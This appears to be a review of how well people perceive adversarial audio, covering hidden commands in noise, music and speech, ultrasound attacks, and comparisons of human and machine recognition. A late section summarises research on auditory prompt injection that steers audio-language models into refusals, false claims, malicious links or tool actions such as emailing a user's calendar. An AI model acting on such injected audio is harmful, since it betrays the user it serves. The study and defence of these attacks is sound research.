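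To test the result, the team recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed simple check questions. In one experiment, people listened to one clip at a time through headphones and said whether it had background noise, such as static or echo. The first round compared clean recordings with masked clips and with clips from a 2018 method by Carlini and Wagner, which limits the size of the change but ignores masking. The second round tested the clips designed to work when played aloud in a room. The d′ values below are new calculations from the group averages.

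| Altered clips | Noise heard in clean clips | Noise heard in altered clips | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | 19% | 66% | 1.29 |
| Masked | 19% | 23% | 0.14 |
| Robust and masked | 6% | 83% | 2.51 |
| Robust only | 6% | 100% | too high to calculate |

Masking worked very well for the clips that only had to succeed as files. Listeners reported noise in them hardly more often than in clean recordings, and the difference was not statistically significant. But those clips all failed in a simulated room. The clips that sometimes worked there sounded noisy to most people, even with masking. The researchers call these robust clips "imperceptible and robust", but by their own results "imperceptible" fits only the clips that are not robust. They say that the robust clips are much easier to tell from clean audio and do not yet work fully when played aloud.

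Listeners reported noise in 19% of the clean clips in the first round and 6% in the second. Qin and colleagues suggest that clean recordings sounded cleaner next to obviously noisy ones. If so, the drop would partly reflect a change in listeners' criterion for reporting noise, which d′ allows for. The rate at which people call a clean recording noisy would also depend on the other recordings they hear.

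In a second experiment, people heard the clean and altered versions of a clip and picked the more natural one. They chose the clean version over the one made with the 2018 method 82% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.29, the same as for single clips. They chose it over the masked version 66% of the time, for a d′ of 0.58, well above the 0.14 for single clips. Chance may explain part of that gap. But a listener who hears only one clip can't tell added hiss from hiss in the original recording, and hearing both versions solves that problem. The victim of an attack will rarely have the original to compare, though someone who knows a song very well might come close to making the comparison from memory.

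In a third experiment, listeners judged whether two clips were identical. They said yes 85% of the time when the clips were identical, 76% when a clean clip was paired with a masked one, and 24% when it was paired with one altered by the 2018 method.

### A less flattering result for masking

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, used a more detailed model of masking and attacked a different neural recogniser. They asked 25 colleagues and friends to judge whether clips were clean or contained unusual noise, artifacts or manipulations. Each person heard two clips of each kind, so each percentage in the first row below is based on 50 answers.

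| | Original | 2018 method | Masked | Robust | Robust and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged clean | 82% | 14% | 36% | 2% | 6% |
| Judged identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% | not asked | 0% |
| Average quality rank (1 is best) | not ranked | 2.58 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 2.56 |
| Average SNR, decibels | none | 22.7 | 7.1 | 15.6 | 3.6 |

Masking helped here too, but far less than in the 2019 study. Listeners found fault with 64% of the masked clips and 18% of the originals, which gives a d′ of 1.27, compared with 0.14 for Qin and colleagues. The question mentioned manipulations, which may explain some of the difference by giving people a reason to be suspicious. Colleagues of the researchers may also have known more about such attacks than the average online listener. With only two clips of each kind, one unusually noisy clip could have changed the result a good deal.

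The last two rows show why a computed noise level can't stand in for listeners. Relative to the original, the masked clips contained about 37 times as much added power as those from the 2018 method. Yet people ranked them clearly higher for quality, because most of the extra power was where the original covered it. (The SNR figures are averages over all the clips the team generated, and listeners heard only a few.)

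None of the attacks produced the exact target phrase when played in a small office with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. When the team adjusted their simulated rooms to resemble the office, the success rate of the robust clips for one phrase rose to 8.4%. As in the 2019 study, the fairly quiet clips failed in a room, and most people noticed the more robust ones.

### Listening for the hidden phrase

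Listeners may hear noise in a song without realising that it contains a command, so Yakura and Sakuma asked them about both. The test used six four-second clips in which DeepSpeech had recognised the command on all ten plays through a loudspeaker and all ten over the radio. Each clip used either a Bach suite, which has no voice, or a pop song by Owl City, which has singing.

For each clip, 25 people recruited online listened three times and answered a new question after each listen:

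1. Did you hear anything abnormal?
2. The clip includes a voice. Did you hear any words, and if so, which?
3. Which of these eight phrases do you believe was included?

The eight phrases included the three that the researchers had hidden and others such as "call john" and "good night". People could also answer that they were not sure. The table gives numbers of people, converted from the published percentages.

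| Music and hidden phrase | Added power, compared with the music | Heard something abnormal | Wrote the phrase | Picked the right phrase | Picked a wrong phrase | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 12% | 9 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Bach, "open the door" | 30% | 14 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Bach, "ok google" | 95% | 12 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 7% | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
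| Owl City, "open the door" | 5% | 11 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| Owl City, "ok google" | 55% | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| All six | | 66 of 150 | 0 | 6 | 40 | 104 |

Forty-four per cent of the answers to the first question reported something abnormal. That is a lot for clips that the paper calls "almost unnoticeable", but the study had no unaltered clips for comparison, and people in other studies reported noise in clean recordings too. The listeners who noticed something described poor sound quality, mentioning fuzzy music, birds in the background, heavy compression and a bad Skype connection, and none mentioned a message. Yuan and colleagues had found similar results with commands hidden in songs. According to Yakura and Sakuma, about 65% of those listeners noticed abnormal noise, but only 2.2% realised the lyrics had changed.

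On the third question, listeners who named a phrase did no better or worse than chance. Most people chose "not sure", so only 46 answers named one of the eight phrases. Guessing would have made about six of those correct, and six were. No clip had more than two correct answers, whereas about three would be expected if all 25 people had guessed, but the difference reflects the many "not sure" answers.

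The 2022 listeners had a d′ of about 0.53 on the spoken sums. By the formula that gave their expected scores for longer lists, people who heard that well would pick the right one of eight phrases about 24% of the time. They would get about 11 right out of 46, and six or fewer only about 4% of the time. These listeners therefore seem unlikely to have understood the hidden phrases as well as the 2022 listeners understood the sums, even though they knew the clip included a voice and had already heard it twice.

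The test could still have missed some understanding, since listeners made no choice in 104 of the 150 answers. A fairer comparison would offer two options, with no "not sure" button, and use many more clips. Until someone runs that test, the 2022 finding shouldn't be extended from the noise-like commands to commands hidden in music.

### Smaller clues from hidden words in speech

In a short transcription test by Ettenhofer and colleagues, each listener heard either the original of a spoken recording or one of four altered versions, and wrote down what it said, including any words in the background. Everyone transcribed the main sentence correctly. Three people also heard other words. Two of them, who heard the robust and masked version, couldn't make the words out, and one of these two described a kind of echo. The third, who heard the version made with the 2018 method, caught the "please"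 in "please open the door".

Listeners identified only one correct word in the whole test, but only about five people can have heard each version. Two of the roughly five who heard the robust and masked clip reported hearing extra words, which would be a high rate if it held up with more listeners. The instruction to listen for background words may also have led people to imagine some.

In a larger test, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019, *SirenAttack*) altered recordings of single words so that a small network classified them as other words, for example "yes" as "no". They played 20 ordinary and 20 altered recordings to each of 200 native English speakers, who chose what they heard from a list of ten words. Listeners recognised 93.5% of the ordinary recordings. They heard 92% of the altered ones as the original word, and none as the word the network output.

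This is good evidence that the original word stayed clear, but much weaker evidence that the hidden word was inaudible, because the original was always one of the options. A person who heard a distinct "yes" and a trace of "no" would choose "yes". To test whether people heard the trace, researchers would have to ask them to choose between the hidden word and a word that was not in the clip.

Even the report of zero answers matching the hidden word is a little odd. With 200 people each hearing 20 altered clips, an 8% error rate means about 320 mistakes. If people had chosen randomly among the nine other words when they made a mistake, about 36 of those answers would have matched the hidden word by chance. Perhaps people confused particular pairs of words, or perhaps the researchers counted how most listeners heard each clip rather than each individual answer.

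Listeners heard clips from an attack with an average SNR of 22.4 decibels. According to Du and colleagues, the music industry's international federation requires 20 decibels for noise to be imperceptible. Still, 38.5% of the participants found the altered clips a little noisy and 10.5% found them noisy. Most of these people blamed the loudspeaker or something else, and few thought the noise was part of the recording. It is hard to say how much of the noise came from the attack without the same ratings for the ordinary clips.

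### Why there may be little to hear

A noise-like command has to contain all the acoustic information that the recogniser needs, and listeners apparently picked up some of it. A perturbation only has to change the recogniser's transcript, and the original recording can supply some of the information for the new one. Yuan and colleagues suggested that sung phonemes help to form the hidden phrase. Yakura and Sakuma's clips fit this idea, because all three phrases needed less added sound in the song with vocals than in the cello piece.

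The perturbation may therefore contain less speech than a noise-like command does, and the music also masks whatever speech is there. Researchers could separate these two explanations by playing the perturbation without the music and asking people to choose between two phrases. If people scored well, the music must have been hiding words they could otherwise have understood. If they still guessed, the perturbation would contain little that a person could use to identify the phrase.

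### Nonsense words and unrelated remarks

In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith hid commands in synthetic speech without noise or distortion. The voice pronounces English sounds, but the words don't exist.

The attack depends on the fact that people can easily tell when speech is meaningless, which recognisers of the time could not do. Google Assistant always matched sounds to real words. When the researchers tried the phrase "voo terg spron" on it three times, it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". They therefore tested made-up words that rhymed with the words of real commands, such as "turn on light" and "what's my name". One nonsense version of "hey Google", which sounds roughly like "zhay dooble", was transcribed first as "change", then as "JD" and "hey dude", and finally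 as "hey Google".

The way recognisers correct mistakes can make this worse. They normally favour words that often follow one another, so once a recogniser has transcribed the first nonsense word as part of a command, it is more likely to transcribe the next ones as the rest of that command.

Bispham and colleagues played twelve successful nonsense clips to native English speakers recruited through Prolific. They included two ordinary greetings, such as "Hello how are you", to check that the listeners were paying attention. After each clip, the listeners said whether they had identified any meaning and, if so, what it was. The researchers call the experiment small-scale and conclude that people could not understand the commands.

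Listeners had to come up with a meaning themselves, as in a free transcription test, so they could easily have had a hunch and not reported it. Because rhymes keep the vowels, syllable count and rhythm of the original, a listener who had to choose between "turn on light" and "what's my name" would probably do well, perhaps much better than the 2022 listeners did with noise-like clips. Even people who found no meaning in these clips would know they were hearing a voice, and might well wonder why it was speaking nonsense to a phone.

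Bispham and colleagues used real sentences against Amazon's Alexa in what they call "missense" attacks. In a proof-of-concept study, an Alexa app accepted remarks as commands although their ordinary meaning had nothing to do with the action. People can hear, transcribe and understand such a sentence without knowing what the app will do with it, so even a perfect score on a comprehension test would not show that they understood the attack.

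### Ultrasound

People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 Hz. An ultrasonic command uses frequencies above that limit, so a person in the room hears nothing while the phone receives speech. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 and called it DolphinAttack. Du and colleagues explain that the attack exploits the non-linearity of microphones.

A perfectly linear microphone would produce a signal proportional to the sound pressure s. A real one adds a small part that depends on the square of the pressure:

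output = a·s + b·s²

Suppose tones at 30,000 and 31,000 Hz reach the microphone together. When the microphone squares their sum, it multiplies one wave by the other, which creates new waves that were not in the air, at the difference of the two frequencies (1,000 Hz) and at their sum (61,000 Hz). The phone's circuits remove the very high frequencies but keep the 1,000 Hz tone because it is in the same range as ordinary sound.

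Speech works similarly. If an ultrasonic tone grows stronger and weaker in step with a recorded voice m, its strength at any moment is 1 + m. The squared part of the microphone's output then contains

(1 + m)² = 1 + 2m + m²

The term 2m is a copy of the voice, and m² adds some distortion. The recogniser receives fairly ordinary speech and transcribes it correctly. Lepori and Firestone's definition requires the system to make a mistake, so under it this would not really be an adversarial example, although the listener is just as unaware of the message.

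If people can't hear an ultrasonic command, giving them a choice of answers can't reveal whether they understand it. But loudspeakers, like microphones, can be non-linear, and a non-linear loudspeaker might turn part of the command into audible sound before it leaves the device. A useful listening test would therefore measure whether people can tell when the ultrasound is on, at various distances and volumes, and would include listeners young enough to hear the highest frequencies.

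### Hidden instructions to audio-language models

A user might ask an audio-language model to summarize a recording of a meeting, and some models can also search the web or send email. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied what happens if an attacker has tampered with the recording but can't see or change the user's request.

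The altered audio steers the model towards a reply the attacker has chosen, such as a refusal, a false claim, a link to a malicious site or an instruction to use a tool. The model may then act on its own reply as if the user had asked for it. The recording therefore doesn't need to contain a spoken command, even a hidden one, so a listener who hears no command hasn't necessarily missed one.

The team tested 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across the different kinds of misbehaviour, on user requests that the attack had not been prepared for. The team also tried the altered recordings on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral AI, where success rates ranged from 14% to 98% depending on the agent and the kind of misbehaviour. The actions included downloading files and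 emailing a user's calendar entries to someone else.

The paper's title calls the changes imperceptible, but the researchers tested this only with computed measures and state that no human subjects took part. The altered clips had average signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 decibels or more. For clips of speech, the predicted listener rating of sound quality was 3.16, and short-time objective intelligibility was 0.92 out of 1.

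The attack disguises its changes as the natural echo of a room. The researchers calculated the SNR by comparing each altered clip with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the figure leaves out the echo itself, which may be the most noticeable difference from the original recording. The intelligibility score estimates how well people could follow the original speech, but not whether they would notice anything added to it. The researchers left masking out of the comparison because work on a defence called Dompteur had shown that simple filtering removes masked changes.

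The disguise could still work well on people. Many recordings have some echo, and a user who has never heard the original can't compare the altered one with it. The listeners who blamed a bad Skype connection for the noise in the Bach clips would probably also accept a slight echo as the sound of a meeting room. A test could play people unaltered recordings, recordings with a natural echo and attacked recordings, and ask which had been tampered with. If people heard the echo in both of the last two kinds but couldn't tell which was natural, the disguise would have worked.

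A user may also be able to notice the attack after the sound has finished. Mistral's small open model, Voxtral-Mini, often asked for confirmation before it sent the calendar entries, and the success rate for that task fell to 59%. But the paper also describes assistants that collect audio from websites and messages by themselves, and perhaps nobody listens to those recordings.

### Results for the four questions

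The table shows what is known about each kind of sound. The first three questions are about the hidden message, not the music or speech around it.

| Kind of sound | Can people write down the words? | Can they tell that it is speech? | Can they understand it? | Can they notice an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like commands (white-box) | Almost never | Better than chance | Sometimes, with two answers to choose from | Not tested |
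| Commands in music (Yakura and Sakuma) | Nobody did | Not tested, since listeners learned that the clip included a voice | No sign of it: 6 of 46 choices were right, as with guessing | 44% heard something abnormal, but nobody reported a message |
| Commands in speech (Qin and colleagues, Ettenhofer and colleagues, Du and colleagues) | One person caught one word | Three people in a small test heard other words | Not properly tested, since the original word was always an option | Many hear noise, especially in clips built to work in a room |
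| Nonsense words (Bispham and colleagues) | Perhaps the sounds, but not the command | Yes, the voice is clear | Apparently not, when listeners had to volunteer a meaning | Listeners were asked only about meaning |
| Unrelated remarks to Alexa (Bispham and colleagues) | Yes, they are ordinary words | Yes | The sentence, but not its effect on the app | Only if they connect the remark with the device |
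| Ultrasound | No, if nothing audible leaks out | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Only from what the device does |
| Hidden instructions to audio-language models (Chen and colleagues) | Not tested, and there may be no words | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested, though the reply may give it away |

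## Does the gap show that machines and people process speech differently?

Some researchers take adversarial examples as evidence that machines and people handle information in very different ways. For noise-like commands, the argument has three steps:

1. A recogniser accepts the clip as a command.
2. People do not understand it.
3. So the recogniser and people process speech differently.

There is good evidence for step 1 in the case of Sphinx, and whether step 2 is true depends on the test. But step 3 doesn't follow without a further assumption. A person wearing earplugs would also fail to understand a command that a phone accepts, but that wouldn't show that earplugs change how the brain processes speech.

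### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone addresses the missing assumption with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Many obstacles can keep a system from using what it knows. English speakers get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar, whereas people who never learned Mandarin can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge.

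Psychologists who study infants and animals often face this problem. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They probably drop things because they have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee's vocal tract can't produce English, so researchers instead taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees really lack this ability.

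Firestone wants researchers to treat machines the same way. Before concluding that a failure shows a deep difference between machines and people, they should give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a task that suits it.

### When the difference is in the ear

Lepori and Firestone argue that if people miss an ultrasonic command only because it lies above their hearing range, the failure is not evidence of how they process speech.

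Changing what either the phone or the listener can detect would test this. A microphone that blocks ultrasound would restrict the phone to frequencies people can hear, so the phone should miss the command too. The developers of the attack proposed a similar microphone as a defence. Alternatively, someone could save the signal inside the phone, after the microphone has turned the ultrasound into audible speech, and play it to a listener, who should understand it fairly easily. Either change would close the gap without altering how the phone or the listener processes speech.

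Firestone describes a similar test with pictures. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several image-recognition networks, then searched for changes that made the networks label a cat as a dog. The successful changes added features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the pictures only briefly sometimes called them dogs. The effect on people was small, but part of the original difference between people and the networks evidently came from the eye.

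Noise-like commands are harder to explain this way, since they are well within the range of human hearing. If anything, listeners receive more of the sound than Sphinx keeps, including the fine detail that contains much of the noise. Perhaps people could use the remaining traces of speech well if the rest of the sound didn't interfere.

Researchers could test this by computing Sphinx's 13 coefficients for each frame of an adversarial clip and building a new sound from them. The new sound would have a smooth, voice-like buzz in place of the noise, so people would hear roughly the information that Sphinx uses. If they understood the command, the noise had been masking information they could use. If they didn't, the coefficients or their hurried timing would not be enough for people. It is less clear whether the first outcome would count as a difference in performance or in competence, because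 ignoring irrelevant detail is arguably part of processing speech.

### What better-than-chance scores show

In the 2022 experiments, listeners chose the correct answer from two options roughly two-thirds of the time. Lepori and Firestone write that such understanding could be evidence of more overlap between human and machine processing than earlier tests suggested, or at least not evidence of a lack of overlap. They also note that Sphinx is not a neural network and that few people today would offer it as a model of the brain, so any overlap with it would be even more surprising.

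The scores show only that some information about the words survives in the clips and that people can use it, not that they use it as Sphinx does. Sphinx has to score every frame of the sentence, while a listener may catch only "spilled" and choose "milk". Because the clips follow descriptions of real speech, almost any system familiar with speech could pick up traces of it in them, whatever its method.

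Much of the gap also remains in these scores. Listeners transcribed clean versions of such phrases with 97% accuracy, so they would presumably have answered the two-option questions almost perfectly with clean speech. With adversarial speech, they got about a third of the questions wrong, while Sphinx recognised over 90% of the phrases when it received them as files. Changing from clean to adversarial speech therefore affects people much more than it affects Sphinx, even on a sensitive test. Lepori and Firestone point out that a difference that remains on such a test deserves more confidence.

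The gap is a poor measure of how large the difference is, because the clips come from a search for sounds that suit Sphinx and not people. Firestone gives an example from vision of how this kind of selection can mislead. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks tested on the same patches declined gradually, which seemed to show that they recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. When another team chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but the apparent fundamental difference had come from testing both on patches chosen for people.

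Someone could also search for sounds that people understand and Sphinx doesn't, starting with a recording of a noisy party. On those sounds, Sphinx would seem as bad at recognizing speech as the listeners seem in the 2016 study. Neither set of sounds would show how often Sphinx and people disagree about ordinary speech.

### The same dispute about images

Firestone had already made a similar argument about strange pictures. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed images that had fooled image-recognition networks to 1,800 people recruited online, across eight experiments. They told most participants that a machine had given each picture a surprising label, and asked them to guess the label. Some pictures were abstract patterns that a network called AlexNet classified as a bagel or a pinwheel. Others looked like coloured television static, or were ordinary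 photographs and digits with small changes.

The table gives their main measure, the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance predicts. It also gives the average agreement, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
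|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: find the one of eight images that fits a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: which other digit did the machine see? | 89% | 16% | 11% |
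| Photographs with a small altered area | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The first two columns of figures give very different impressions. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person who guesses at random matches the machine once on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would give 45% agreement even if everyone guessed at random. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

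However, the low average with the long list probably reflects the same modest ability as the 74% score with two labels. The formula that related the number of possible messages to a listener's score can be used here too. It predicts that someone who picks the right one of two labels 74% of the time should pick the right one of 48 about 12% of the time, close to the 10% observed. In comments published with *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reviewers noted that the new analysis still found agreement significantly above chance.

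The more important disagreement is about what people used to choose labels. On 21 of the 48 patterns, people agreed with the network no more often than chance in the first experiment with 48 labels. A few others looked like the object the network named, such as a pattern of crossing lines that it called a chain-link fence. For many of the rest, people seemed to notice a colour or a curve and rule out labels that didn't fit. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns. One, which the network called a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve. Half of their 200 participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while the other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a glowing orange curve. Across the ten patterns, agreement with the network was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with similar ones, when guessing would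 give 25%.

Zhou and Firestone had also tried to make the choice harder, by offering the network's second-ranked label. But the network had given its first label more than 99% confidence, so the second was not necessarily the one that would tempt a person most. The reply has a weakness too, since the researchers picked the tempting labels by eye. If they had looked hard enough for labels that people would prefer, they could have brought almost any score down to chance. But the network had all of these labels available and still gave almost all its confidence to one, whereas a person who sees a glowing curve may be unable to decide between a volcano and a lamp.

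Agreement also depended on which pictures the researchers used. In another experiment, they showed people two pictures that the network put in the same category with equal confidence, one chosen for looking most like the category and the other for looking least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first kind and below chance on the second. The researchers then generated static-like images with a standard method and asked people which of three matched a label. People scored at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image.

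Zhou and Firestone expected that people would fail with some pictures. They mention a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon, in which the changes can be too small to alter a single dot on the screen. Such a failure would come from the limits of the eye or the display, much as people miss ultrasound because of the limits of the ear. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same method produced both pictures that people could match and pictures that they couldn't, and that other attacks change only an object's colour or the angle it is seen from. People see those changes and ignore them. People also have no trouble hearing noise-like commands.

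Another of Zhou and Firestone's suggestions applies to adversarial speech. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but AlexNet can't make this distinction because it has to pick the best label from its list. Similarly, once a sound has passed Sphinx's crude filter, Sphinx searches for the words that fit it best, and it can't report that the sound is a little like "okay google" but isn't speech. A person transcribing the clip can leave the line blank. This may explain some of the difference between the 2016 scores for Sphinx and for people, but it can't explain all of it, since Sphinx picks out the exact phrase from a vast number of possible ones.

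### Sounds that a network treats as the same

Feather and colleagues' work on model metamers avoids many of these problems. The team built these sounds to produce the same response in a network as a real recording. People struggled to recognise the metamers when the responses were matched at a late stage of the network.

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the word in a metamer, not to judge whether it sounded identical to the original. People can notice changes in a speaker's voice that don't affect the word, so even a good model of word recognition would fail a test that required identical sound. If a network is insensitive to the same differences as people are when they recognise words, people should be able to name the word in its metamers. If they can't, the network is insensitive to something they need, though success wouldn't prove that the network works like a person.

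The test also controls for the way people had to answer, because the same people named words in both ordinary recordings and metamers, using the same list of 793 words. Any trouble with typing, attention or an unfamiliar word would affect both. The network by design gave the same answer for both, but people did far worse on the late-stage metamers, so the way they had to answer can't easily explain the result.

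The speech test is still not sensitive in Lepori and Firestone's sense. Someone who heard as well as the 2022 listeners did on the spoken sums would choose correctly from its 793 words less than 1% of the time, but might do noticeably better with only two words to choose from. The image version of the study provides better evidence because viewers had only 16 categories to choose from. For all ten networks in the main image experiments, viewers' accuracy fell to near chance at the latest stages, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in their mistakes. If viewers had seen a hint of the right object, they would probably have confused similar categories more often than unrelated ones.

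So these networks do differ from people. But other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. By the reasoning in step 3, two networks with similar designs and the same training would then process speech differently from each other. In a sense they do, since each has its own blind spots, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that machines and people differ fundamentally. Dujmović and colleagues make the same point about adversarial images, many of which don't fool a second network either.

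If the quirks of a single network make its metamers unrecognisable, metamers made for several networks at once should be easier for people to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this with pictures, switching between networks every few steps while adjusting the image. Late-stage metamers for single networks were still unrecognisable, but those made for several networks could look natural and recognisable.

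Zhou and Firestone similarly conjectured that adversarial images will tend to look to people like whatever machines take them for, provided that the attack is visible, robust and works on many systems, and that those systems recognise ordinary images as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues' results don't fit this so well. They used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified in the same way. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the other labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when they were similar. The difference may arise because these images only had to produce the same final label, while a metamer has to reproduce the activity of a whole stage, which leaves far less freedom. A noise-like command also only has to produce the right transcript, so making it work on ten recognisers might not be enough to make it understandable to people.

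### Speech with the timing changed

Another way to compare machines and people is to damage ordinary speech and see at what point each can no longer recognise it. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel cut recordings into short pieces, altered each piece and gave the result to several neural recognisers. They then compared the recognisers' errors with published results for people.

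People and recognisers performed very similarly on many of these tests. People can follow speech well when it is cut into short pieces and each piece is played backwards, as long as the pieces are no longer than about 50 milliseconds. The recognisers did well at similar lengths. Abdullah and colleagues' 2019 attack also reverses short pieces of a recording, so if the pieces are that short, reversal alone probably won't hide the words from people.

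The recognisers also resembled people when the recording was sped up or slowed down. Both got worse as the change increased, and speeding up did more harm than slowing down. At four times the normal speed, the recognisers did very badly. Sphinx may tolerate the shortened phonemes of the white-box attack, but cutting phonemes to a third of their normal length would presumably make both these neural recognisers and people less accurate.

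People and machines can produce similar results while processing speech differently. Adolfi and colleagues warn that similar results may only show where speech carries its information. If most of the useful information changes over a certain length of time, scrambling speech at that scale will hurt any system that depends on that information. The same warning applies to the traces of speech that listeners and Sphinx both detect in an adversarial clip.

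The clearest difference came from a manipulation called repackaging, which speeds up short pieces of speech and adds silence. For example, squeezing 250 milliseconds of speech into 83 and adding 167 milliseconds of silence keeps the total length the same but makes the speech three times as fast. People understand very little speech at that speed without the silences and a good deal more with them, and they do best when the silence roughly makes up for the lost time. None of the recognisers improved, and they made more mistakes as the amount of silence increased.

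Researchers disagree about why silence helps people. It may restore the sentence's rhythm of loud and quiet parts, or it may give brain rhythms time to keep up. Another explanation is that people process speech on two timescales at once, roughly 25 to 50 and 150 to 250 milliseconds, and can rely on the longer one when the shorter one is disrupted. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the recognisers lack any such mechanism and would need a different design, not just more training.

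It is plausible that machines and people process speech differently, since recognisers with quite different designs all failed in the same way, but the study didn't test this by training a recogniser on repackaged speech. Firestone gives a reason for caution from image recognition. Image-recognition networks tend to go by texture, so they call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures with misleading textures, the networks began to go by shape, which suggests the difference from people was not as deep as it had looked. Speech recognisers may likewise have learned to treat a silence as a gap between words because nothing in their training discouraged it.

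The systems in this comparison also predate OpenAI's release of Whisper, which was trained on roughly 680,000 hours of audio, according to *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). A recogniser trained on so much varied speech might handle repackaged speech better, and this would be easy to test.

Repackaging, which adds short silences to speech, could also help explain why people find adversarial commands so hard to understand. If the hurried phonemes cause much of the difficulty, the silences should make the clips easier to understand. If the silences made no difference, the noise would be the more likely cause.

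### What a single transcript hides

People who fail to transcribe a clip correctly may still have understood something about it, and a recogniser may likewise have computed information that its transcript omits. Sphinx keeps 100 candidates while it searches, but its transcript contains only one. In the 18 out of 100 attempts where it got the loudspeaker clip wrong, it may have ranked the real command second or dropped it early in the search. Lepori and Firestone leave open whether tests of machines need the same care as tests of people. Firestone notes that image-recognition networks usually produce a ranked list of labels, which contains more information than the single answer people normally give.

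Researchers could give a recogniser the same two-option test as the listeners. The fairest choice would be one that the clips were not designed for, such as Whisper. It would probably transcribe many of the 2022 clips wrongly, but it can still calculate how probable each of two phrases is for a given clip. Familiar or short phrases may get a higher probability whatever the sound, so the test should subtract the preference that the recogniser shows for plain hiss:

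preference = log [P(A | clip) / P(B | clip)] − log [P(A | hiss) / P(B | hiss)]

Here A is the phrase in the clip, B is the wrong option, and P is the probability that the recogniser gives to each. If the result is above zero, the clip has moved the recogniser towards the right phrase. If Whisper transcribed none of the clips correctly but favoured the right phrase two-thirds of the time, its results would look much like those of the human listeners. The 2016 gap would then have been between Sphinx and both humans and other machines.

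A fair test should not assume perfect human listeners either. Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A machine may take hiss for a command, but people make similar mistakes. The 2022 listeners, who had been told to expect English, often reported hearing it in clips played backwards.

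### Sounds that a question suggests

Expectations also affect machines and helped Google Assistant turn nonsense words into commands. Attackers can also exploit the predictability of speech. Xie and colleagues used a language model to guess the rest of a speaker's sentence, which helped them raise a recogniser's error rate from about 2% to 36%. That language model was part of the attack, not the recogniser, so the result isn't evidence of the recogniser's own expectations.

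Audio-language models offer a closer parallel to priming, since a user can suggest to them in words what a recording contains. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked six models about sounds that were not in the recordings. Given a recording of ocean waves, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly said no when asked whether seagulls were audible, but it described the seagulls when asked how far away they seemed.

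The team used recordings of everyday sounds and music. For each one, they chose two absent sounds that would fit the scene and two that wouldn't. In some tests only the written question mentioned the absent sound. In others, a computer-generated voice mentioned it in the audio, for example by saying that it had definitely heard a dog. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro accepted that the sound was there:

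| How the sound came up | Unlikely sound | Plausible sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it there?" | 11% | 22% |
| A question that takes it for granted | 60% | 71% |
| A voice mentions it, then "describe everything you hear" | 26% | 39% |
| A voice mentions it, then a question that takes it for granted | 67% | 80% |

Another language model judged the answers, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with people 92.4% of the time.

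Plausible sounds fooled Gemini more often than unlikely ones in every row, which resembles the way listeners fill in a word that fits the sentence. But the wording of the question mattered more than the likelihood of the sound. Measurements on a different model, Qwen2.5-Omni, suggest a possible reason, because that model gave less weight to the audio when a question assumed the sound was present. Gemini may have answered the question about gulls without checking the recording, rather than "hearing" them in the waves. That would be closer to a witness going along with a leading question than to a listener suddenly understanding sine-wave speech.

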